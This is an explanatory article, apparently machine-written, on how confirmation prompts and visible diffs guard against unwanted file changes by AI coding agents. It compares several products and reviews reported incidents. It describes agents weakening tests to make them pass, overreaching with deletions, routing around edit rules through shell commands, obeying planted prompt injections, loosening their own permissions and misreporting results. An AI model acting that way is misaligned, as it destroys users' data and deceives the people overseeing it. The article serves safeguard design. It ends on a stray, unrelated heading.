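# Confirmation prompts and visible edits as safeguards against unwanted file changes by AI agents

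## What unwanted file changes are these safeguards meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Millions of people now run agents on their own computers, mostly to write software, and these agents can create, overwrite and delete files with the same privileges as the user. Two common safeguards against unwanted changes are confirmation prompts, which let the user allow or refuse a specific action, and foreground display, which shows the edit in the window where the user is working. Both depend on the user paying attention when the prompt or edit appears.

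### How an agent changes a file

The model only produces text and cannot open a file itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request to, for example, replace one line of a named file with another. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, breaks the instruction "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Longer jobs can take hundreds of rounds of requests and results.

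Every request passes through the harness, so a safeguard has to be built into it. A developer can write "leave my settings alone" in the instructions, and the model may well comply, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that such instructions only shape what the model attempts. The harness enforces the permission rules.

An agent can change files through a built-in editing tool or a shell command. With an editing tool, the harness can identify the file and show its new contents before the change is made. A shell command is a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter, and it can start any program on the machine. For example, `rm notes.txt` deletes one file, while `npm test` runs a project's tests, and its effects depend on what those tests do. The harness has the text of a shell command but no list of the files it will change.

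Programmers have long been able to inspect an edit with a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. They also use version control, usually the program Git, to store successive versions of a project so that they can compare them and go back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Git leaves gaps because it tracks only selected files inside one project folder and skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

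### One failing test and three edits

A hypothetical web shop gives 10% off orders of €200 or more. The source code in `pricing.py` calculates the total, and `test_pricing.py` contains a test, a short program that checks that an order of exactly €200 comes to €180. The test fails, and the developer asks an agent to fix it.

The agent finds and corrects a real fault in `pricing.py`, which gave the discount only above €200. The test still fails because a rounding fault produces a total of €179.99. So the agent rewrites the assertion to require only a total below €200, which any discount would satisfy. The new code also triggers a warning, and the developer's test program is set to treat warnings as failures. The agent uses a shell command to turn off this setting in a file in the developer's home folder, and the test passes.

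The developer wanted the first edit. The other two are unwanted changes, meaning file changes that the user did not ask for and would not accept if they understood them. The second condition matters because sometimes the code is right and the test is wrong, and then a developer would be glad to have the test rewritten. No rule about file names can distinguish that case from an unwanted rewrite. The difference depends on what the developer intended, so there is a decent reason to ask them.

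Agents weaken tests often enough that the practice has a name. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, calls it "test-oracle tampering" and includes any change to the tests, assertions, skips or expected outputs used to judge the code. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, offers a partial explanation. If passing tests are the only feedback, an agent can take the easiest path and produce code that passes without doing what the developer wanted. This also happens outside research settings. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including several in which the agent changed assertions instead of fixing the program. In another report, an agent corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file along with all the server configurations and access tokens in it.

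### Why an agent would do this

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The incidents the company cites from its internal log all come under the first, overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The agent in the example did this when it switched off warnings in the settings file to get a test to pass. Anthropic adds that such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

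*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks to measure unwanted actions by agents. An action counts as overeager if it falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, and the agent deletes the junk and also `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system.

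Whether the user's consent is spelled out or only implied makes a large difference. Claude Code overreached in none of the paired scenarios when the instructions contained a block listing what the user consented to, but the rate rose to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed only that block. Few people write out such a list before asking for a tidy-up, so the second figure is closer to ordinary use. The four products they tested also differed widely, with rates of 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4–27.7% in the three more permissive ones. The benchmark measures agents with the permission gate disabled, so these results are not evidence that people refuse bad edits when a prompt shows them one.

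An agent can also make the same edit through an honest mistake. It might assume the settings file affects only one project when every project on the machine uses it, and so misjudge what Anthropic calls the "blast radius", or how much an action affects. Zhong and colleagues describe a much worse mistake, in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not escape the tilde. In a shell command, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead.

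Unwanted changes can also come from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an agent looking up the warning might land on a web page with a sentence telling AI agents to add to the settings file a line that downloads and runs a program. Attackers have hidden such text in project files, bug reports and web pages. In some of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the attackers gained lasting access to the victim's machine.

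The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such a model might loosen the agent's own permission settings, though the task doesn't call for it, so that later edits need no approval. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum summary of a later risk report, the company still had no evidence of covert misalignment, though a model that deliberately underperforms would be hard to detect. Anthropic has acknowledged overreach, however, writing in its 2026 system card (a safety report) for the Mythos 5 model that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions.

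The weakened test is hard to classify because the agent did make the failing test pass. Zhong and colleagues file such cases under pursuit of the wrong goal, while Qu and colleagues treat reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, as a separate problem from overreach. The label matters less for safeguards, because Anthropic's defence is to block the action in all four cases, and a changed line looks the same in a diff whatever caused it. But the cause does affect how easy the problem is to spot. A command that deletes the home folder looks absurd to anyone who reads it, whereas overreach looks sensible and an attacker can choose wording that looks harmless.

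### Preventing a change and noticing one

Forced confirmation is meant to prevent an unwanted change before it happens. The harness holds the tool call until the user answers, and if the user says no, the file stays as it was. Claude Code works this way in Manual mode, which asks before most file edits and shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. New sessions now usually start in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions.

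Foreground display is meant only to make the user notice a change, so it does not have to pause the agent. The diff appears in front of the user after the agent edits a file, and a user who dislikes the edit can interrupt the agent or undo it. If there were no way to undo the edit, the user would only learn what had been lost. In Claude Code, pressing Escape once cancels the running tool call. Pressing it twice lets the user return to an earlier state, because the harness copies a file before the agent edits it.

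Many products put a diff inside the confirmation prompt, but a harness may also prompt the user about a file they cannot see, or show an edit without prompting. A silent change is one made with neither a prompt nor a visible edit.

Lorrie Faith Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) places security messages on a scale from passive to active. Users can easily ignore a passive message, but they must respond to the most active kind before they can continue, so forced confirmation belongs at the active end. Foreground display is harder to place because an edit that fills the screen draws more attention than a changed icon but still leaves the user free to look elsewhere.

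### What has to go right

A prompt can stop an unwanted change only if it appears before the change takes effect and the user examines it, recognises the problem and refuses. These conditions condense longer lists. Cranor separates noticing a message, attending to it for long enough, understanding it and knowing what to do about it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says overseers must have the power to avert the harm, know that it is coming and how to avert it, be able to carry out the action, and want to do so.

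The chance of success is then a product, in which the bar means "given that":

P(stopped) = P(asked in time) × P(examined | asked in time) × P(refused | asked in time and examined)

The formula works even if the three steps aren't independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. It leaves out the case where the user refuses without reading, which also stops the change.

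Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of unwanted changes trigger a prompt in time, that the user examines half of those prompts, and that the user recognises and refuses 60% of the bad changes examined. The prompts then stop 24 of every 100 unwanted changes (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24). Of the 76 that get through, 20 never triggered a prompt in time, 40 triggered a prompt that the user didn't examine, and the user examined and approved the other 16.

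The result is poor even though none of the three numbers is terrible. It can never be higher than the lowest factor, and perfecting any one factor would still leave it below 50%. Perfect coverage would raise it from 24% to 30%, perfect recognition to 40%, and perfect examination to 48%. A designer also can't adjust the factors independently. Extra prompts raise coverage but may lower examination, since people who have clicked "approve" all day stop looking closely.

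If the developer had the invented 24% chance of catching each of the web shop's two unwanted changes, and catching one made no difference to the other, they would stop both about 6% of the time and neither about 58% of the time. In practice, the odds for the two changes would differ. The test edit goes through the editing tool, so the prompt can show a diff in which "exactly €180" becomes "less than €200", and a developer who reads that line has a fair chance of objecting. The settings change arrives as a shell command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that file edits come with informative diffs, whereas most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The developer could read the whole command and still not know that the setting applies to all projects. A command can also delete data, or a file read can expose a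 secret, without leaving any trace in the finished code, which is why *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) separates reviewing code from approving actions.

Displaying edits in the foreground also works only if the edit appears, the user notices it and sees what is wrong, and there is still time and a way to reverse it. Anthropic relies on edits being reversible when it lets those inside the project folder run in auto mode without a check by the second model, reasoning that people can review them through version control. That is reasonable for `test_pricing.py` if somebody does review the changes. But the settings file is in the home folder, outside the project's Git history, so a developer who notices the change a week later may have to remember what the line used to be.

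## How does a forced confirmation work, and when is the file changed?

Take the edit that weakens the web shop's test, and suppose the developer runs Claude Code in Manual mode. The model has decided that `test_pricing.py` should accept any total below €200. So far nothing on the disk has changed, because the model has only written a tool call. Simplified, the call looks something like this:

```
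tool:     Edit
file:     test_pricing.py
replace:  assert total == 180.00
with:     assert total < 200.00
```

### From tool call to written file

The harness first compares the call with its rules. In Claude Code, a rule can deny a call, make the harness prompt the user, or allow the call to run. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic explains that the first match decides, however specific the other rules are. If a developer allows edits to all Python files but requires a prompt for files whose names begin with `test_`, then `test_pricing.py` matches both rules and the harness prompts the user. It would still do so if the allow rule named that exact file.

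Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, settles such conflicts with numbers. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999 and belongs to a tier, and Google's *Policy engine* combines the two:

final priority = tier + priority / 1000

The matching rule with the highest final priority applies. Built-in rules are in tier 1, the user's own rules in tier 4 and an administrator's in tier 5. A user's rule with priority 10 has a final priority of 4.010, so it overrides the strongest built-in rule, at 1.999, but no user's rule can reach 5. Users can therefore switch off the prompts that come with the product, but not those an administrator has added.

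If the result is "ask", the harness holds the call and shows the developer the file name, the diff and a choice of answers. The file still contains the old assertion while the prompt is open.

If the user approves the change, the harness writes the file and reports the result to the model. Claude Code also checks that it is writing to the right place, because a path can be a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file somewhere else. An allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and the file it points to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the check.

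If the developer answers no, Claude Code leaves the file unchanged and tells the model that the edit was refused. In the main conversation, a no without a comment also ends the agent's turn. If the developer adds a comment, such as "the test is right, fix the rounding", Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working. The comment is worth the few seconds it takes, because a no alone leaves the test unchanged but also leaves the total at €179.99. The refusal applies only to this call, so the model can propose the edit again or try it with a shell command that the rules for edits may not cover.

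If nobody is there to answer a forced confirmation, for example when a script starts the agent overnight, the file is not changed. Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny" in such runs. Claude Code also refuses calls that need approval, unless the developer has set up another way to approve them. So does Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*.

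### How long a yes lasts

Most prompts offer more than one way to approve an action. In Vibe's terminal version, pressing 1 allows the action once, 2 allows it for the rest of the session and 3 allows it always. A user who presses 2 or 3 also approves edits that the model hasn't written yet.

Choosing "always" can undo much of the point of asking. In the code editor Zed, that choice can either add a rule for a pattern taken from the current request or change the default for the whole tool, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*. Suppose the agent first proposes the good edit to `pricing.py`, and the developer reads it carefully and chooses to always allow the whole tool. The weakened test comes next and goes through without a prompt, unless a stricter rule covers that file.

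VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets the user approve edits to a single file or, in some prompts, to a folder. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* defines the folder as the nearest Git repository that contains the file, usually the whole project. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that closing the window doesn't withdraw an approval given for a session, and that the approval can still apply when the user resumes the session.

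Claude Code is stricter about edits than about shell commands. An approval for file changes expires when the session ends, while "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that covers future sessions in the same repository. The harness offers these broader approvals only if the prompt can show everything they would allow.

### Files that always need a yes

Few people want to confirm every edit, so most of these products let them single out the files that matter. The rules use path patterns. In the common notation, `*` stands for any characters within one file or folder name, and `**` stands for any number of folders. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* gives this example for VS Code, where `true` means that the edit needs no prompt:

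```
"**/*": true,
"**/.vscode/*.json": false,
"**/.env": false
```

The first line approves edits to every file. The other two make exceptions for the project's editor settings and for files named `.env`, which often hold passwords and keys. The developer of the web shop could add `"**/test_*.py": false`, and the edit tool would then need confirmation before changing a test. Even good changes to tests would need confirmation, because the pattern is checked only against the file's path.

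Patterns are also easy to get wrong, and a wrong one may produce no warning. In Claude Code, a leading slash refers to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not to the top of the disk. A rule for `/secrets/**` in the user's personal settings therefore protects a folder inside `~/.claude` and ignores the project's own `secrets` folder. A path rule written for the Write tool never matches anything, because Claude Code checks all file changes against rules for Edit. Zed includes a checker so that users can test a pattern before they rely on it.

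Some files get extra protection without any rule from the user. In Claude Code, these include the `.git` and `.vscode` folders, the agent's own configuration, and shell startup files such as `.bashrc`. An allow rule in the settings can't approve edits to these in advance. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks the user in manual mode, sends the edit to the reviewing model in auto mode, and allows the edit in the mode that bypasses permissions. Other programs read and act on most of these files. For example, `.bashrc` contains commands that run when the user opens a terminal.

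Vendors differ on which files belong on such a list. Claude Code's list includes `.envrc` but not the similar `.env`. Vibe asks before reading or editing either file, even if the user has set the tool to "always", unless the path is on that tool's list of exceptions.

### When the harness saves first and asks later

For an ordinary edit in VS Code, the harness writes the file first, highlights the change in the editor, and then offers Keep and Undo buttons. This review after writing is easy to mistake for a confirmation prompt because the user sees a diff and makes a choice in both.

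Microsoft's guides disagree about what the buttons do. The tutorial *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that changes "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". The reference guide correctly states that pending edits are already on the disk, so a test run at that moment uses the changed files. A security researcher who tested the editor found the same in 2025 and wrote in GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that the "keep" option therefore "does nothing". Keep only removes the mark showing that the edit is awaiting review. Undo changes the file again to restore the old text.

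Saving first lets the agent test its own edits. As the GitHub post explains, the agent makes incremental changes to several files. If the correction to `pricing.py` existed only as a proposal, the agent would run the tests against the old code and learn nothing about its fix. Waiting for an answer at every step would also solve this, but the developer would have to stay there to respond.

If the developer never answers a prompt, the old file stays in place, whereas an edit that has already been written stays on the disk even if nobody reviews it. VS Code also treats a file's pending edits as kept when the developer adds the file to the next Git commit through the editor's own panel. An older VS Code harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, has an optional timer that keeps edits automatically after a delay.

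For `test_pricing.py` the delay does little harm, because a weakened assertion has no effect until someone runs the test, and Undo fully restores the original. But some programs watch their files and reload them after every change. If the web shop is running on the developer's laptop with automatic reloading, the new pricing code may be calculating totals before the developer has read the diff. Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, also saves project edits immediately, and Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that with auto-reload on, the changes might run before users can review them.

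This is more serious for settings files, because a setting can control which programs start, what they may access, or which of the agent's actions need approval. If the program reloads the file at once, the new setting takes effect while the user is still reading the diff. Undo then restores the file's text but can't reverse what the program did in the meantime. In response to security reports about this problem in 2025, VS Code added a forced confirmation before edits to sensitive files, a feature that GitHub (2025) announced that September.

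VS Code now combines the two arrangements. It asks about sensitive files before saving them and lets the user review everything else afterwards. Microsoft's security guide describes approving an edit and accepting its result as "separate decisions", and a sensitive file can go through both. The user can skip the approval step by choosing "Allow all", turning on auto-approval for every project, or saving an approval for that exact file beforehand.

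### Which products ask by default

Most users never change these rules, so the defaults matter a great deal. The table below gives the defaults for changes made with the editing tool when the user is present and can answer. "Project" means the folder in which the agent is working. The entry for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The entry for Cursor also draws on Cursor's *Run Modes*.

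| Product | Edit inside the project | Edit outside the project | Files with stricter rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Saves without asking | A second model reviews it | Protected paths: a second model reviews the edit | Anthropic |
| Codex | Saves without asking if the folder is under version control; otherwise OpenAI recommends read-only | Asks | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only | OpenAI |
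| Cursor | Saves without asking | Asks if External-File Protection is on; default not stated | Configuration files: asks | Cursor |
| VS Code | Saves, then offers Keep or Undo | No separate default stated | Sensitive files: asks | Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | No separate default stated | None stated | Google |
| Zed | Asks | No separate default stated | Zed's own settings: asks even if the user allows everything else | Zed |
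| Mistral Vibe | Saves without asking | Asks | `.env` and `.envrc`: asks | Mistral |

With default settings, five of the seven products save an ordinary project edit without asking first. Only Gemini CLI and Zed would show the developer a prompt before the agent weakened the test. Vendors now keep forced confirmation mainly for files outside the project and for configuration.

By default, Codex checks at startup whether the folder is under version control and recommends automatic editing only if it is, because the user can then get the old version back. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it doesn't establish whether the user wants the edit. The weakened test also falls well within the cases where most products don't ask for confirmation.

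The boundary does help with the web shop's third edit, to the settings file in the home folder. If the agent used its editing tool, Codex and Vibe would ask for confirmation, and Claude Code would send the edit to its reviewing model. In the example, though, the agent used a shell command.

The VS Code row describes the editor's own Copilot agent under its default setting, Manual permissions, which doesn't ask about every action despite its name. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex as agents, each with its own modes, and it lets Copilot work in a separate copy of the project, where sessions always run without prompts. GitHub's 2025 post lists a confirmation prompt for edits outside the project as a new safeguard, but Microsoft's current approvals guide gives no default for such edits.

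Comparisons like this go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Claude Code started in Manual mode for Enterprise customers and for developers who pay by usage, but by November auto mode was the built-in default on every plan. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May 2026, though they can get the same behaviour by leaving the list of allowed actions empty. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Google planned to stop serving Gemini CLI to free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026. Google's *An important update* (2026) promises continued access for business licences and paid API keys, so the Gemini CLI row now applies mainly to them. The Zed entry is based on documentation from March 2026, the Codex entry on documentation from June and the Gemini CLI entry on documentation from August, so any of them may be out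 of date.

### Telling the agent to ask first

With a forced confirmation, the harness holds the call whether or not the model would have asked first. A developer can also tell the agent, "Ask me before you change anything." The agent may then stop and ask, and its question can look much like a confirmation prompt on the screen, but this relies on the model to follow the instruction.

An agent deleted email even though a safety researcher had told it to confirm before acting. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* states the general point: "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement."

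An instruction can fail even if the model would have followed it. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. This is called context compaction, and it can remove the user's instruction. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as a reviewer and blocks actions that go against a limit the user has stated, such as "don't push". The agent can't lift the limit by deciding that its conditions have been met. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that compaction can lose it and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

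In Claude Code's plan mode, the model is instructed to study the project and propose changes without making any. Normally the harness also blocks edits until the user approves the plan. But if the user started the terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, the harness doesn't block them. The model is still instructed not to edit files, but any edit it attempts goes through.

To protect an inbox, the harness has to hold the call that deletes a message until the user approves it. Codex always requires approval for an action in a connected app or service if the tool's description marks that action as destructive. A delete function might not trigger the prompt if its developer forgot to mark it as destructive.

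Instructions are still worth giving. In the benchmark of overeager agents, Claude Code overreached far less when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to. Instructions can also make distinctions that a path pattern can't. "Ask me before you change what a test checks" covers the weakened assertion but not a corrected typo in the same file, while `**/test_*.py` forces a confirmation for both. A developer who cares about the tests could reasonably use the pattern to make the harness stop and the instruction to make unwanted edits less likely.

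## Which file changes never reach a confirmation prompt?

The pattern `**/test_*.py` makes the harness stop for confirmation when the agent changes a test with its editing tool. It has no effect when the agent changes the same test with a shell command, which is how the agent in the web shop example changed the settings file. Other changes also bypass the prompt, and most can happen without ill intent. The best evidence comes from the public complaints that Zhong and colleagues collected.

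### What the 290 reports contain

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

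They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents, where harm was confirmed, 49 exploits, where someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws that nobody has shown to cause damage. The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, while the analysis of causes covers all 290 reports. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100 and reviewed its output. For the other 190, they saw the agent's labels before choosing their own, which can bias a reviewer towards agreeing.

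Agents damaged files by writing to them in 44% of the incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Some of the writes destroyed data just as deletion would, by emptying files or replacing real data with invented data. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%), where the project's Git history can't help undo it.

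The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by making up test results. So a user who relies on the agent's closing summary will often get no warning. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8% (the figures are rounded). The damage was easy to repair in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, all (23%) or part (17%) of what was affected was permanently lost. Each percentage excludes reports that didn't give the relevant information.

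### Why the reports can't give a rate of harm

These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to damage a file. Calculating that would mean dividing the number of sessions with harm by the number of all sessions, but the collection contains only an unknown share of the harmful sessions and no count of all sessions. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but their rates of harm would be about the same if people ran Claude Code three and a half times as often and were equally likely to report harm from either.

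The figures also depend on who writes the reports. People complain about harm they have noticed, so we would expect users to have noticed at once in a high share of reports even if many changes go unseen. The cases in which the user never noticed come from security researchers. The figure for permanent loss may well be too high, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to post about it.

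Some reports are wrong. In March 2026, a Claude Code user reported that the program was wiping uncommitted work every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) recounts the evidence, which included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a live reproduction of the fault. According to an update quoted on Hacker News, the user later traced the fault to a tool they had built, running on the same machine. Anyone classifying the original report would have had good reason to call it an incident.

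The reports are much better evidence of how file changes get past the safeguards than of how often they do. One well-documented case is enough to show that a gap exists, however rare it is.

### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to the model that chose the action, the harness that carried it out and the user who was supposed to review it. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

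| Where the cause lies | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instruction not followed | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | Guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Fixed policy too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | Auto-approval | 80 |
| | Prompt gave too little information | 31 |

The wrong actions include 76 cases in which the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In another 50, the model understood the task but went too far. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 cases, the model used a tool incorrectly. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports and had lost the instruction through context compaction in another 28. One agent explained that it tends to "skip the step of checking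 the rules" when it is busy with a problem.

The harness had a part in 75% of the reports, the model in 58% and the user in 36%. These figures don't establish that harnesses are the main cause, because the sample includes 83 weaknesses, many of which are presumably complaints about a product's safeguards, and because a harness can only fail to stop a bad action if something else produced one. Among the guardrail failures, a shell command got round the rules for built-in tools in 77 reports, a command filter misjudged what a command would do in 52, and a sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose to protect the files in 41.

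### Rules for the editing tool don't cover the shell

Path rules apply only to the harness's own tools, so any program started by a shell command may still be able to access a file they protect. The 77 reports in this group describe agents that used the shell, or could have used it, to do what the rules for built-in tools were meant to prevent. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent can treat a refusal as another obstacle to finishing its task.

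Removing the shell would close the gap but make the agent far less useful. Built-in tools perform a fixed set of operations, and running tests, installing packages and building software all require other programs. Some researchers favour agents that have only a shell.

Most harnesses check the text of each command against a list of patterns before it reaches the shell. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code's Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. Copilot's rules took up 5,600 lines of code.

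Adding more rules can't solve the underlying problem. Many programs can delete a file, so blocking one by name leaves the others available. A program that normally only reads files may also write to them when given different arguments, so allowing it by name can permit more than the user expected. Commands joined on one line are even harder to classify.

Zed offers such rules in its own editor, but its developers write that a rule banning a command can't reliably keep an agent out of the folder that the command manages. They think these rules work well as a guideline for a well-behaved agent but fail against an attacker. That seems right, but the rules are still useful because most agents aren't trying to hide anything, and an overeager agent that deletes files in the most obvious way will trigger the prompt.

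A change can also happen after the agent has finished. Code that an agent has written into a project may run when the user next builds the project in an ordinary terminal. The harness isn't involved in that build, so its rules and prompts don't apply. Zed lists this among the things its sandbox doesn't cover.

### An approved build command with hidden effects

Suppose the web shop's developer asks the agent to package the shop for release. The agent proposes `make package`, and the harness shows the command and waits for approval. `make` is a common tool that runs the steps listed under a named job in a project file, the Makefile. The developer has seen the command many times and approves it.

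The Makefile starts a script, which starts a second script. The second script puts the program into an archive and then clears out whatever customers don't need. A colleague wrote that last step for a build server, where the project folder is a disposable copy. On the developer's laptop it is the only copy:

```
shown in the prompt:   make package

created:               dist/shop.zip
deleted:               test_pricing.py
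deleted:               .env
```

The prompt appeared in time, and the developer may have read all of it, but it didn't include the name of either deleted file. The developer's rule for test files didn't trigger a second prompt, because the agent never used the editing tool. Git can restore the last committed version of `test_pricing.py`, but not later changes. The project's Git settings exclude `.env`, so its passwords are lost unless there is another copy.

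The developer would have had to open the Makefile and both scripts to refuse this command for the right reason. Some developers would do that for an unfamiliar project, but hardly anyone does it for a command they ran yesterday.

Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks of this kind, in projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. Each task asked the agent to do something routine, such as run a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes), but the command also did hidden damage. In one task, the deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Some scripts were in plain view, others were behind several layers, and three were compiled programs with no source code to read.

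Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before going on. Copilot also failed 10, and in its one success it read the packaging scripts and spotted the deletion. Gemini CLI failed nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex first tried each command in its sandbox, ran into a restriction, and asked to run it outside. The researchers didn't count this as a success because Codex still named only the command when it asked.

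A program answered the prompts in these tests by a fixed rule, so the tests didn't measure how people would have responded. The models date from early 2026, and stronger ones may read more of a script before running it. That would reduce bad commands but wouldn't make the prompt any more informative. The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that lists the files a command has changed and holds the changes until the user commits them.

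### Approvals given in advance

Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. Some users turn on what developers call "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues note that users may otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session, and conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. That is plausible, but a report that approvals were off doesn't establish why the user turned them off. The user could also have been impatient or confident in the agent.

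Narrower approvals can also cover far more than the user intended. In one case the researchers illustrate, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file outside the project. Codex wrote a long line of shell code with its own error checks, then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have approved in-place edits to other files too. A rule approving only that exact line would have been nearly useless, because Codex was unlikely to write it again.

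If the web shop's developer tells the harness to always allow `make package`, the approval is tied to the command's name, so it still applies after a colleague or the agent changes the script.

Users sometimes remove a protection for one job and forget to restore it. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project, so the user saw no confirmation prompt. Zhong and colleagues count this as a failure of fixed policies, since a rule that blocks legitimate work gives people a reason to remove it.

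In the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, the harness did show a prompt. A prompt to run a project's setup script, for example, can look routine while authorising any code inside it. These reports and the auto-approval reports make up the 105 attributed to the user, with a few counted under both. Calling the user the cause is a little harsh when the information needed to refuse wasn't on the screen.

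### The loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The story spread quickly through articles such as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, but its only source is that one post, which has since disappeared from Reddit. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

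The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections in the copy, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the 11 tasks went well. The last was to rebuild that copy, called the "mirror".

An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the developer's live files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. By Antipov's figures, it removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The agent violated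 the instruction about the originals by mistake, because it took them for part of the copy.

None of the published accounts mentions a confirmation prompt or the permission mode the developer was using. In Manual mode, as Anthropic describes it, the harness would normally have prompted him before running the script, but in auto mode the reviewing model would have decided whether to run it. If a prompt did appear, it probably showed a command to clean up the old mirror, which was what the developer wanted. If the agent had created the script with its editing tool, a diff could also have shown the code. Even then, the developer would have had to know about the junctions and realise that the script would follow them.

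The developer certainly saw a message from the agent telling him to stop and read because it had broken something, but by then the script had finished. Watching the screen would have helped only a little. If it ran at an even pace, the script deleted about 540 files a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to understand what was happening and press Escape would already have lost thousands.

None of the accounts reports that the files were recovered. The script had also gone through the `.git` folder, and InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. There was no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Reddit users suggested file-recovery programs and Windows' own shadow copies, but no published account says whether either worked. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the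 history as unrecoverable, but it relies on TechRadar's account and doesn't independently confirm this.

### William Baude's lecture notes

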